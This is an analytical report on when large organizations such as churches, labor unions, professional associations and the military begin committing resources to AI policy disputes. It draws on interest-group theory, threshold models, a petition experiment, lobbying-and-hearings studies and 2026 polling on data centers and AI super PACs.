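# Predicting when dormant constituencies mobilize on AI policy

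## Dormant constituencies and what counts as mobilizing

Public policy on artificial intelligence (AI) takes shape mostly among the companies that build AI systems, a few groups that campaign on them, and officials responsible for technology. Many larger and older organizations, including churches, labor unions, professional associations and armed forces, have a stake in the outcome but have had little involvement. They have members, money and the public's attention, and they can change the course of a dispute when they enter it. Researchers on interest groups have long asked when such organizations get involved.

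A constituency here is a set of people with a shared stake in an issue and at least one organization able to speak for them. The millions of people who dislike AI are not a constituency, because no organization can speak for them all. The neighbors of a proposed data center (a building full of the computers that run AI) become one only when somebody founds a group to represent them. A constituency is dormant when it commits no resources to influencing the issue. Its members may still know and care about it. For example, a church can preach about AI every month and still be dormant in this sense.

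Four constituencies fit the description well enough to study.

- **Religious bodies** teach about work, war, family and what a human being is, and AI touches all of these. Many also run schools and hospitals that buy AI systems.
- **Labor unions** bargain over jobs for members who increasingly fear losing them. In Gallup's polling, as Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year before.
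- **Professional associations**, such as medical societies and bar associations, write the standards for work that AI can now partly do. Plenty of their members use the same tools and gain from them.
- **The military** buys AI, may have to fight with it and lives with its failures. Serving officers answer to civilian politicians, so they cannot campaign as a union can.

A body with that much at stake can still do nothing, because its members' interests lead to action only if an organization with a budget, a board and other business decides to act. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks running around the clock on Interstate 35 (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His stake is direct, but before his worry leads to political action, some organization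 has to decide that it outranks wages and pensions this year, find a person who understands the subject, and risk annoying members who disagree.

### Opinion, position and action

Commentary on AI politics often runs together what the public thinks, what an organization has declared and what an organization is actually doing.

Public opinion is the easiest to measure, and it appears to favor AI guardrails overwhelmingly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 91% thought guardrails important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). These figures can't show on their own whether a movement is about to form, because they don't measure salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they think about politics. In an October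 survey that EconoTimes also reported, 35% of adults named AI among the most important issues for their vote, against 85% for the economy and 84% for the cost of living. The two polls asked different questions of different people, so the gap between support for guardrails and the salience of AI is only rough, but it is far wider than polling error.

Measured salience also depends on how the pollster asks. The 35% comes from a question that let people pick as many issues as they liked. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), voters had to name the single most important issue facing the country. About four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

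A stated position is an organization's official view, such as a resolution, policy paper, or signed letter. It is a better guide than opinion to which side the organization would take if it acted, but a poor guide to whether it will act, since an organization can adopt a position quickly and never return to it. Committed action means that the organization uses resources it could have used elsewhere.

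Groups can also act without favorable public opinion. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited a poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Yet AI investors and executives founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) described it as starting with $140 million.

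### Five levels of activity

A five-level scale makes it easier to distinguish talk from commitment. Each example below is a single act, and the group behind it may have gone further since.

| Level | What the organization does | An example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps silent | The Writers Guild of America, the union of US film and television writers, signed a 2020 contract with the studios that had no terms on AI |
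| 1 | Its leaders make remarks, or it sets up a study group | Pope Francis spoke about AI to the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 |
| 2 | Adopts a formal position | The American Medical Association passed its first policy on AI in medicine in 2018 |
| 3 | Commits staff, money or lobbying | The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, lobbied in 2023 for a California bill to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks |
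| 4 | Enters open contest by lawsuit, strike, ballot or election campaign | The Writers Guild struck for 148 days in 2023, with limits on the studios' use of AI among its demands |

A constituency is dormant at levels 0 to 2 and mobilizes when it moves up to level 3 or 4. The Writers Guild went from one end of the scale to the other in three years, so a constituency that is silent now may not stay silent.

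The line falls between levels 2 and 3 because that is where a body starts spending money to change the result. Up to level 2, it commits little more than a speech or a convention vote. A study group also costs money, but that money goes toward learning about the issue. The scale measures commitment rather than influence, so a body can be very influential at level 1. A papal address, for example, may move more people than a small lobbying office does.

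Some cases are close to the boundary between levels 3 and 4. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, a super PAC network that favors tighter regulation, on condition that nobody use the money on elections. That donation is level 3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network itself without that condition, so his donation is level 4.

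Threats are harder to classify. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Guardrails Action, an AI safety group, warned politicians in a letter that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Guardrails Action exists to campaign on this subject, so it was never dormant. If a denomination or a medical society sent the same letter, it would stay at level 2 until it acted on the threat by hiring organizers or buying advertisements.

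### What a prediction has to name

A prediction that can be scored has to specify the body, the level, the question and the date. "The churches are going to mobilize on AI" leaves these out.

The body matters because organizations within one constituency want different things. Construction unions gain work from data centers, while clerical unions mainly face automation. The level matters because without it a forecaster could count a sermon as proof that the forecast was right. The question matters because AI policy includes disputes over jobs, weapons, chatbots for children, electricity and more, and a body may fight hard on one while ignoring the rest. Without a date, a forecast that a large organization will act can always come true later.

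Early in 2026, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" in the year's politics, adding to anxiety about the economy without dominating the campaign. After the November elections, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. His forecast is hard to judge because the issue's ranking supports it but the share of voters who considered it a major factor counts against it. His more specific remark, that the issue would reach voters through data centers and worker protection, is easier to check and has held up better.

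### How issues reach the agenda

Salience is one of the terms political scientists use to describe how issues rise and fall. Another is agenda-setting, the process by which some issues get the attention of the public and government and others do not. It comes before any argument about what to do. In October 2026, AI was competing for legislators' limited time with prices, health care and a war with Iran.

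A policy image is the way people commonly understand and describe an issue, for example as progress or as danger. AI has several images. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compared a survey from February and March with another from June and July. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Frequent users were much less likely than people who never used AI to expect a negative effect (29% against 54%), but they opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate (60% against 64%). Many people evidently separate AI as a useful tool from AI as a data center in their area, and an organization that doesn't respond to one image may respond to the other.

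A venue is an institution with the authority to decide an issue, such as a committee, court, agency, state or town. Data centers need land, electricity and permits, so town councils and state governments have a say over them, but not over the design of an AI model. New York and Texas had both paused permits for large data centers by the time of the Annenberg center's second survey. The choice of venue changes who has influence, since a pastor whose calls no senator returns may know every member of the town council.

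A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or shock that draws public and official attention at the same time. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a standard example. The seven-point rise in workers' fear for their jobs may be important, but it is not a focusing event because it was not sudden.

### AI politics at the end of 2026

By December 2026, unease about AI was widespread and bipartisan. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. People acted on this unease mainly by opposing local data centers. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones 2026) presents a Gallup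 poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their area, 48% of them strongly. *Not in my backyard* (Fox 10 Phoenix) compares this with the 53% who would oppose a nuclear plant. According to a Data Center Watch count cited by Brookings, local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. In November, voters also sided against data centers in most local ballot measures about them.

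Industry donors spent heavily and got less than they had hoped. Leading the Future and Public First, which want different rules, together spent $50.7 million on the party primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI regulation bill. They then pulled back, and Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, as did their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina. These losses do not prove that the money hurt the candidates, since these Republicans ran while polls put their party's president at 32% to 36% approval.

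Most of this activity came from AI companies, groups founded to campaign on AI, and angry neighbors. Who enters next matters to officials, among others, because they tend to consult groups that are already involved. If they write a law without the doctors or the unions, both may oppose it later, when it is harder to change. Officials also misjudge the public. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, 6% expected AI or data centers to be among voters' top three issues, against 93% for inflation. Compared with the exit polls, this was an underestimate, though a smaller one than it appears, because staff could name only three issues while voters could call any number a major factor. Still, a legislator who relied on the 6% figure would have been poorly prepared for questions about AI at a town meeting.

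For companies, a new opponent with lawyers and a national membership is a more serious problem than a dozen protesting neighbors, and learning of one before choosing a site or backing a bill costs far less than learning of it afterwards. Campaigners have the tightest budgets of the three and the most to gain from good timing. The Guardrails Alliance, which employees of the big AI companies organized to press for oversight, is funded by small donations. Such a group can court perhaps two or three national bodies in a year. It will get meetings but no action from a body that is years from moving, and it will have little left to discuss with one that has already settled its position.

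## Why organizations with a stake in an issue stay silent

### Disturbances and free riders

In 1951 the American political scientist David Truman argued that interest groups form more or less spontaneously when something disturbs people's lives. *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America* (Walker, 1983) describes the sequence. An economic or political change leaves people worse off, they talk and realize they share a problem, and if they mind enough they found an association to represent them. The association may threaten others, who then organize too, as employers might in response to a union. Waves of organizing follow until things settle down, and the next disturbance restarts the process.

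If Truman was right, a long silence means the disturbance has not been bad enough yet, and a forecaster should watch the size of the harm. The economist Mancur Olson replied in 1965 that people can know they share an interest and still do nothing about it. Much of what interest groups lobby for goes to everyone in the affected group, whether or not they helped, so a person can free-ride, or benefit without contributing.

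Suppose a law requiring a human in every heavy truck would be worth $500 to each of a million drivers, and a campaign to pass it needs $10 from each. Together they would gain $500 million for $10 million. But if one driver's $10 raises the odds of winning by one in a million, his expected gain from contributing is a twentieth of a cent, and he gets the $500 anyway if the others win without him. He therefore has little financial reason to contribute. Olson called large groups in this position latent. Small groups have less trouble because one member's gain may exceed the cost of the whole campaign. A few AI investors and executives could start a super PAC with $140 million partly for this reason and partly because they are wealthy.

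Walker suggests in a footnote that Truman and Olson may not contradict each other. A disturbance raises the stake, and free riding determines how much of the higher stake turns into action. Olson's argument is more discouraging for forecasting, though, because if he is right, harm can grow for years without anyone organizing.

### Who pays for organizing

Groups exist anyway, and Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are benefits that only members get. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors reason to join by offering a journal and help with malpractice suits. Its lobbying was a by-product, which members funded with dues they would have paid anyway. Later writers widened the list of incentives. A textbook in the library of Achieving the Dream, an education nonprofit, divides them into material (money or goods), solidary (the company of similar people) and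 purposive (the cause itself).

In 1969, the political scientist Robert Salisbury focused on the person who sets up a group. He described this person as an entrepreneur who offers benefits in exchange for dues and succeeds by keeping internal strain low and competing well with rival groups. In a chapter on interest-group membership, Sabatier notes that Salisbury still followed Olson in treating material self-interest as the main motive. Most later scholars gave more weight to political beliefs and the cost of getting information.

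In 1980 and 1981, Walker surveyed national associations that were open to members and interested in federal policy, and received 564 usable responses. He found that the groups' survival depended on their members, but even more on their leaders' success in raising money from outside patrons. He also concluded from earlier studies that groups typically don't last if they represent disadvantaged people, rely on dues and offer members little besides the cause. On that evidence, the Guardrails Alliance, the AI employees' group that runs on small donations, has chosen a difficult way to fund itself.

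*Resources and Agendas* (2021) restates Walker's conclusion that a group's path to organizing depends on whether it has an existing membership to build on or access to a patron. Churches, unions and professional associations already have members, who joined for worship, wages or professional standing and pay dues or give offerings whether or not anybody mentions AI. Free riding therefore explains the silence of unaffiliated people much better than that of a national church. Walker's figures can't settle the matter, because he left out trade unions and groups devoted to worship. The silence of established organizations has to come largely from how they choose among issues.

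### How an established organization chooses its issues

The best evidence on how groups choose which issues to prioritize comes from Australia. *Why do interest groups prioritise some policy issues over others?* (Fraussen, Halpin and Nownes, 2020) reports a survey of 1,353 national interest groups, conducted from September to November 2015, which 370 answered. Groups rated on a five-point scale how much each listed consideration mattered when prioritizing an issue, and the researchers combined the ratings into five drivers.

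| Driver | What the questions covered | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Internal responsiveness | Members' interests and preferences, the group's mission, its leaders' interest | 4.22 |
| Niche | Whether similar groups are neglecting the issue or could use help with it | 3.61 |
| Salience | Attention from government, the public and the media, or a recent crisis | 3.55 |
| Capacity | Staff experience and money | 3.28 |
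| Political opportunity | Allies and opponents in government, and the chance of winning | 3.05 |

Members ranked first by a wide margin, and the chance of winning ranked last, with its four questions averaging close to the middle of the scale. The ranking probably overstates members' weight, because it relies on self-reports and the head of a membership organization is unlikely to admit that members come second. It does fit the theory, since an organization that depends on dues has more to fear from its members than from a lost vote. The sample excluded companies and public entities, so the results don't cover armed forces.

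The researchers then tested whether a group's characteristics predicted its answers. Groups that described their members as "very involved" scored about 0.2 points higher on internal responsiveness. Groups active in more policy areas paid more attention to salience, by about 0.04 points for each additional area, or roughly 0.4 for ten more areas. A church with views on everything from housing to war should react to the news somewhat more than a specialist society. These effects are modest, and all the characteristics together explained only 5% to 13% of the variation in any driver, so knowing what kind of body an organization is gives a forecaster little help in predicting how it picks its issues.

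Interviews with 17 prominent groups show how organizations choose issues in practice. One group put each candidate issue through four tests: evidence of harm, evidence that people care, a real chance of changing something within twelve months, and a fit with the group's other work. Few issues passed all four. Most passed two or three, and staff argued over the rest. Even an issue that had done fairly well could be dropped because nobody was free to work on it. Another group described an issue that had little political or community support after its annual congress but moved up the list later, when outside conditions changed. Nothing in that account suggests that the group's stake in the issue had changed.

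Groups also have little room for new issues. *Interest groups and agenda-setting styles* (Halpin and Fraussen, 2021) reports that in a typical year the median Australian group monitored about eight issues, gave staff time to five and took a public position on three. A majority said that at least 60% of the issues they dealt with were long-standing. A group typical in both respects would have staff time for at most two newer issues. AI competes with every other new issue that year, so a group can be worried about AI and still have no one working on it.

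### Division among members

Fraussen and colleagues asked whether an issue was among members' stated preferences, but not whether members disagreed about it. This omission matters because division among members is probably the strongest reason why an organization with money and a stake in an issue does nothing, though this view is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

Disagreement among members is harder for a leader to overcome than most other obstacles. If no one on staff understands AI, the organization can hire someone, and if money is short, it can share the cost with an ally. But taking a side when members disagree is riskier than staying silent. Few people joined a medical society or a church because of its stand on AI, so an organization that stays silent on the subject loses almost no one. Taking a side may drive away members on the other side, along with their donations,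 and may bring a challenger at the next leadership election. Professional associations and the labor movement both face this risk, since AI helps some of their members and threatens others.

Division also helps explain why so many bodies stop at level 2. A committee can draft a call for "responsible" or "human-centered" AI that no member will vote against, but a lobbyist has to support or oppose a particular bill, and a bill has losers. Hiring a first lobbyist may take little money, but it is when members who disagree first learn which of them the organization will disappoint. A unanimous vote on a vague resolution is therefore weak evidence that the body is close to acting, since the vote may be unanimous only because the resolution avoids the question that divides members.

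### A simple entry rule

The considerations so far fit into one inequality. An organization enters a dispute when

(expected effect × stake) + membership gain > campaign cost + cost of division.

The expected effect is how much the campaign raises the chance of the result the organization wants. The stake is what that result is worth to the members. Membership gain is the dues and donations the campaign attracts, and the cost of division is the dues and donations lost when members who object leave.

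In a hypothetical example, a professional association has 100,000 members who each pay $400 a year. A bill on AI would be worth $40 million to the members. A campaign for the bill would cost the association $1.5 million and bring in 500 new members, who would add $200,000 in annual dues.

| Invented case | Expected effect × stake | Gains in all | Costs in all | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree | 5% × $40m = $2.0m | $2.2m | $1.5m | Enters |
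| 3,000 members would resign | 5% × $40m = $2.0m | $2.2m | $2.7m | Stays silent |
| Same split, but the bill is close to a vote | 8% × $40m = $3.2m | $3.4m | $2.7m | Enters |
| Same split, double the stake, no bill in sight | 2% × $80m = $1.6m | $1.8m | $2.7m | Stays silent |

When members agree, the campaign comes out $0.7 million ahead, but losing 1,750 members, less than 2% of the membership, would erase that gain. In the last row, the stake is the largest in the table, yet the organization stays silent because the campaign could change very little. This silence puzzles outsiders who look only at how much a constituency stands to lose.

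Leaders may also give members' gains less than full weight. The $2.0 million in the first row goes to members, while the $1.5 million comes out of the association's own budget. If leaders count the members' gain at only a quarter of its value, total gains fall to $0.7 million and the association stays out even when everyone agrees. This is Olson's problem recurring inside an organization that has already solved it once, and it is one reason the effect on dues can matter more to leaders than the effect on the law.

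Boards don't calculate this. One of the Australian interviewees said there was "no such thing as a mathematical formula" for choosing issues, and a church would not put a dollar value on its view of human dignity. The rule also leaves out competition between issues, since an organization may drop an issue that passes for one that passes by more. It gives the chance of winning a central role, although the Australian groups ranked political opportunity last. Either leaders underrate how strategic they are, or they care less about winning than the rule assumes. The rule is mainly useful for asking which term a given event would change. A wave of layoffs raises the stake, a bill in committee raises the expected effect, and a quarrel at the annual convention raises the harm from division.

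### Waiting for others to go first

Under the rule so far, each organization decides alone. In practice, its costs depend on who else is already involved. A leader whose members object to a campaign can point to the other associations that have joined, and some members who would have resigned will stay. In the invented case where 3,000 members would resign, suppose each similar association already involved cuts that number by 500, which saves $0.2 million. With two others involved, costs are $2.3 million against gains of $2.2 million, and the association stays out. With three, costs fall to $2.1 million and it joins, so its threshold is three.

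Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

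The mathematics is short. Let r(t) be the proportion rioting at time t and F(x) the proportion of people whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold the current riot has reached will be rioting at the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the first crowd, one rioter satisfies two people's thresholds (0 and 1), two rioters satisfy three, and the number keeps growing. In the second, one rioter satisfies only one person's threshold, his own, so the process has already stopped. The average threshold in the two crowds is almost the same, 49.5 and 49.51. Reporters would describe a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other, as Granovetter remarks, and they would be wrong about the people in both.

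Organizations can be very willing to act and still do nothing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which every member has a threshold of 1, meaning each will act once one other member has. All of them are eager, but they wait forever for someone to throw the first rock. Similarly, if ten denominations would each gladly be the second to lobby on AI, none will start, even though a survey of their leaders would find strong support for action.

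Macy and Evtushenko also questioned how fragile these outcomes are. In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly, while in the newer model their probability of acting rises smoothly as the crowd nears their threshold. In the newer model's main setting, someone with a 30% threshold who sees 20% of the group acting has about a 12% chance of joining anyway. In simulated groups of 100, drawn from a population with an average threshold of 25%, Granovetter's version produced near-total participation a quarter of the time and failed otherwise. In the newer model, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because occasionally someone joined early and filled a gap in the thresholds. Groups of 1,000 got there in about 10 rounds.

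Groups of 10 stayed unpredictable, with a spread of outcomes after 100 rounds of 21 percentage points, against 27 in the strict version. This matters here because a constituency has at most dozens of national bodies, and fewer than ten of them may watch each other closely. Thousands of individual nurses or parishioners could be easier to forecast than the few organizations that speak for them. The simulations can't show when organizations will act, since a round might stand for a week or a year. Nobody can directly observe an organization's threshold either, which limits how useful the idea is for forecasting.

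### Hidden preferences

The economist Timur Kuran added a reason why even close observers misjudge how near a group is to acting, which is that people hide what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model each person has a private preference x, from 0 (content with the government) to 1 (wants it gone), and a guess S at the share of people who publicly oppose it. The person sides openly with the opposition when

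F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x).

F and f are the rewards of belonging to the opposition and to the government's camp, such as company, protection and standing, and each grows with the size of the camp. N is the satisfaction of being sincere. The model omits what the person would gain from a change of government because, as Olson argued, one person's support hardly affects whether it happens. Most people who dislike a government keep quiet while S is small. A minor event that raises S a little can lead the least patient to speak out, which raises S again, and a government that looked secure can fall in weeks.

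Kuran's evidence is that revolutions have surprised well-informed people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. As late as December 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini's aides were looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out the next April. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's revolution. Kuran extended the argument to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991) and predicted that revolutions would keep surprising the world. He returned to that claim in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995), part of a symposium on prediction in the social sciences.

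The claim may not hold as widely as he suggests. He chose his main cases because they were surprises, and he concedes that some large changes come gradually and in plain view. Hidden opinion can also sometimes be measured. His own notes on Eastern Europe cite opinion surveys from the communist years and an official Czechoslovak bulletin that printed poll results with a warning not to show them even to friends. And at least one writer questioned the Soviet Union's future long before it collapsed in 1991. The Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in the title of a 1969 essay whether it would survive until 1984.

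Statistical forecasting tests Kuran's argument more systematically. In 2010 Goldstone and colleagues published a model that predicted political instability across countries with high accuracy, mostly from the type of government, with partial democracies split by factions at greatest risk. Kuran's argument would seem to make such accuracy unlikely. But a later reassessment, *The Future is a Moving Target*, found that the model's accuracy varied a great deal over time and peaked in 1995 to 2004, the same years Goldstone's team had used to validate it. Structural conditions evidently help identify which countries are at risk, but more reliably in some periods than in others, and knowing that a country is fragile isn't enough to predict the month when instability will begin.

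It is unclear whether Kuran's argument applies to democracies. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he listed Donald Trump's election and Brexit among the surprises that hidden preferences cause. But polls before both votes showed fairly close contests, so an ordinary polling error would explain the surprise about as well. Most people aren't hiding their views on AI, and with 64% telling pollsters that it is developing too fast, there is little hidden discontent left to reveal. Concealment is more likely inside organizations, where a delegate may not want to criticize data centers in front of colleagues who build them, and a serving officer has to be careful in public about weapons policy. Kuran's warning still has some force there, because a leadership that looks united from outside may include many people who are waiting for someone else to speak.

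### An experiment on AI and willingness to act

If people are already open about their discontent, something else must explain why it doesn't produce more action. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether political messages about AI move people to act. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about how AI and automation affect the economy. A control group of 3,304 read nothing. The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether respondents would sign one of three Change.org petitions, and gave a link to the chosen petition at the end of the survey.

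In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign. In the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign and about 3% did. That is only about one in fourteen of those who said they would, though signing took just a few clicks. Part of the gap may be due to where the link appeared. The researchers wanted it beside the question, but the polling company did not allow that.

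The messages changed opinions more than they changed willingness to act.

| Message | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant effect |

The pessimistic row matters most for dormant constituencies. A warning about lost jobs raised support for government intervention by nearly seven percentage points, but it did not detectably increase people's willingness to sign anything. Campaigners who judge a message by its effect on opinion could therefore count this one as a success even though it may not mobilize anyone.

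The second half of the paper's title, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential," overstates this result. The two messages that offered some reassurance reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points from a starting level of 45%. The third, a pessimistic statement closest to what an opposition movement would use, had no such effect. The researchers also couldn't link actual signatures to the messages people had read, so the finding concerns only what people said they would do, which was a poor guide to what they did in this survey. Reading three paragraphs by an invented politician is also not much like living through a political fight in which parties, opponents and friends take sides. The results support the narrower conclusion that reassuring or two-sided messages slightly lowered people's stated willingness to sign a petition.

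The experiment also tested individuals, and organizations decide differently, but its results are relevant to divisions among an organization's members. Of the people who actually signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. An association whose members resembled these signers would most easily agree on a statement that both welcomes AI and calls for protection, and such a statement would commit it to very little.

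Some of these results are probably a better guide to 2026 than others. Survey respondents have long promised more than they do, and that has probably not changed, so a union that polled its members on AI today should still heavily discount the share who say they will act. The effects of the messages are more likely to have changed. The statements were about jobs and the economy, not data centers, which have since become the main subject of local opposition. When the researchers resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents in December 2024 and January 2025, the effects on policy preferences had already disappeared. The fall in willingness to sign came from people without a settled view of how AI would affect work, who made up about 30% of respondents when asked in their own words. That group is probably smaller after two years of headlines and an election in which AI companies spent heavily, so a reassuring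 speech would have fewer people to dissuade from signing.

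## How government action draws organizations in

A campaign can achieve little while no government body is considering its issue, so the entry rule gives even a rich and united organization reason to wait. Some political scientists therefore look for the causes of mobilization inside government. They call this the demand side of lobbying, because a legislature or agency that takes up a subject gives organizations on every side a reason to lobby.

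### How a concern becomes an interest

*Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2005) makes the most detailed case for this view. It uses a narrow definition from earlier research on Washington lobbyists, in which a want becomes a political interest only when government action affects it or might affect it. A nurse who distrusts software that recommends treatments has a concern, which becomes an interest if her state proposes a rule on such software. The hospital that bought the software and the company that sells it then have interests too, so the same proposal can mobilize both supporters and opponents. Some organizations start lobbying reluctantly. The paper gives the example of Microsoft, which avoided Washington for as long as it could but eventually gave in.

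A hearing also gives organizations reason to think their effort may not be wasted. *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* (2009), a follow-up study by Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues, reports that each two-year Congress receives more than 8,000 new bills, of which about 400 become law. For most groups, the greatest uncertainty is whether anyone will take up their issue. A hearing reduces that doubt for everyone at once, which makes it especially useful to organizations that are waiting for each other. For example, the ten hypothetical denominations that each wanted to be second could all respond to the same hearing.

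A forecaster can test this demand-side account against Truman's. Truman would expect a larger harm to bring more organizing. On the demand-side account, if two constituencies are equally harmed and a committee takes up only one group's complaint, that group will organize more.

### What one more hearing is worth

In the late 1990s, US law required an organization that spent more than about $20,000 on lobbying in six months to file a report for each subject it lobbied on, from a list of 74. Leech and colleagues gathered more than 45,000 of these reports from 1996 to 2000. They counted reports from organizations lobbying for themselves separately from those of hired lobbyists. Then they matched 56 of the subjects, which covered about 85% of the lobbying, to a record of congressional hearings.

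In the simplest model, each additional hearing on a subject in a year was associated with 1.67 more reports by organizations and 2.9 more by hired lobbyists. The average subject had 12 hearings and the busiest had 119, so the model predicts about 180 more reports by organizations and 310 more by hired lobbyists for the busiest subject than for the average one.

| Reports the model predicts | At 12 hearings | At 119 hearings | Difference |
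|---|---|---|---|
| By organizations | 103 | 282 | 179 |
| By hired lobbyists | 167 | 477 | 310 |

Most of that difference comes from comparing unlike subjects. Health care has more hearings than District of Columbia affairs, but it also has more money and more companies. The researchers added controls for federal spending, the number of firms in each field, and the amount of lobbying in the previous period. With all of these in the model, each additional hearing was associated with 0.25 more reports by organizations and 1.96 more by hired lobbyists. At those rates, going from 12 hearings to 119 would add about 27 reports by organizations and 210 by hired lobbyists. The number of firms no longer had a detectable effect. The estimate for organizations is uncertain because it met only the loosest conventional test of statistical significance and the final model used only 42 observations.

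The follow-up study gave stronger evidence that government attention draws organizations in, though the effect seems gradual. It covered sixteen half-year periods from 1996 onward, with 364 observations in the final model. Each additional hearing was associated with 0.18 more organizations and about 2 more hired lobbyists, both clearly distinguishable from zero. Twenty additional hearings, roughly one standard deviation, would bring in fewer than four organizations in the first six months. But organizations that register usually stay registered, so the gains accumulate. If the additional hearings continued at that rate for two years, the model implies about 14 more organizations, compared with an average of 113 per subject.

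Hired lobbyists respond more strongly to government action than in-house lobbyists do, which makes sense because signing a contract is easier than opening an office. Leech and colleagues expected in-house lobbying to depend more on years of hearings than on a recent burst, because an organization may first have to persuade its own factions. They couldn't separate the two effects because subjects with many hearings in one year also had many over the previous decade.

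### When the president leads

Baumgartner and colleagues also built an index of presidential activity from executive orders and State of the Union addresses. In nine fields where presidents are most active, including defense, labor, health care and education, more presidential activity was associated with fewer lobbying reports. They attribute this to lobbyists shifting to the executive branch, where the law requires them to report contacts with senior officials but not with most agency staff. Once the model accounted for presidential activity, the estimated effect of a hearing rose from 0.18 to 0.30 organizations and from about 2 to about 3 hired lobbyists.

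Unions, medical societies and the military all work mainly in fields on that list. Fewer lobbying reports in those fields could mean that organizations have lost interest or that they are talking to the White House, and the reports don't show which.

### Hearings as a predictor

The demand-side studies are more useful for identifying where lobbying is dense than for predicting when a newcomer will arrive. In the first study, taxation drew an average of 563 organizations and unemployment about 8, while banking stayed between 107 and 135 for the whole period. For an average subject, the number of reports by organizations was 16 times its standard deviation over time, and the number by hired lobbyists was 5 times. The previous period's count explained about 98% of the variation in the next, so a forecaster who repeated the last total would nearly always have been close. Hearings alone explained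 7%.

Stable totals don't rule out newcomers either, since one organization can join as another leaves. The studies counted reports without tracking individual organizations, so they can't show how often a silent organization entered after a hearing. Some fields changed quickly. In the longer study, for example, the number of organizations lobbying on bankruptcy ranged from 17 to 110.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. Organizations ask friendly committee chairs for hearings, so lobbying may produce the hearings that seem to attract it. Controlling for past lobbying removes the effect of steady pressure, but not the effect of a new campaign that hires lobbyists and obtains a hearing in the same six months. A sudden shock could also cause both. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, for example, gave legislators and lobbyists a reason to pay attention to AI at the same time.

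A hearing can help forecast mobilization without causing it, but only if it comes first. The main models compare hearings with lobbying in the same period, so they provide little evidence about lead time. Baumgartner and colleagues cite some evidence of a sequence across venues, from research in which congressional hearings stimulated lobbying on the same subjects in state capitals, even after accounting for the states' own activity. An organization that watches only its own legislature could miss that signal.

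### Counting who lobbies on AI

AI lobbying has grown by every measure, though the measures count different things. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counts organizations. It counted about 460 that lobbied on AI in 2023, which ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* put at more than 190% above 2022. Its count for 2024 was 648, according to *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025).

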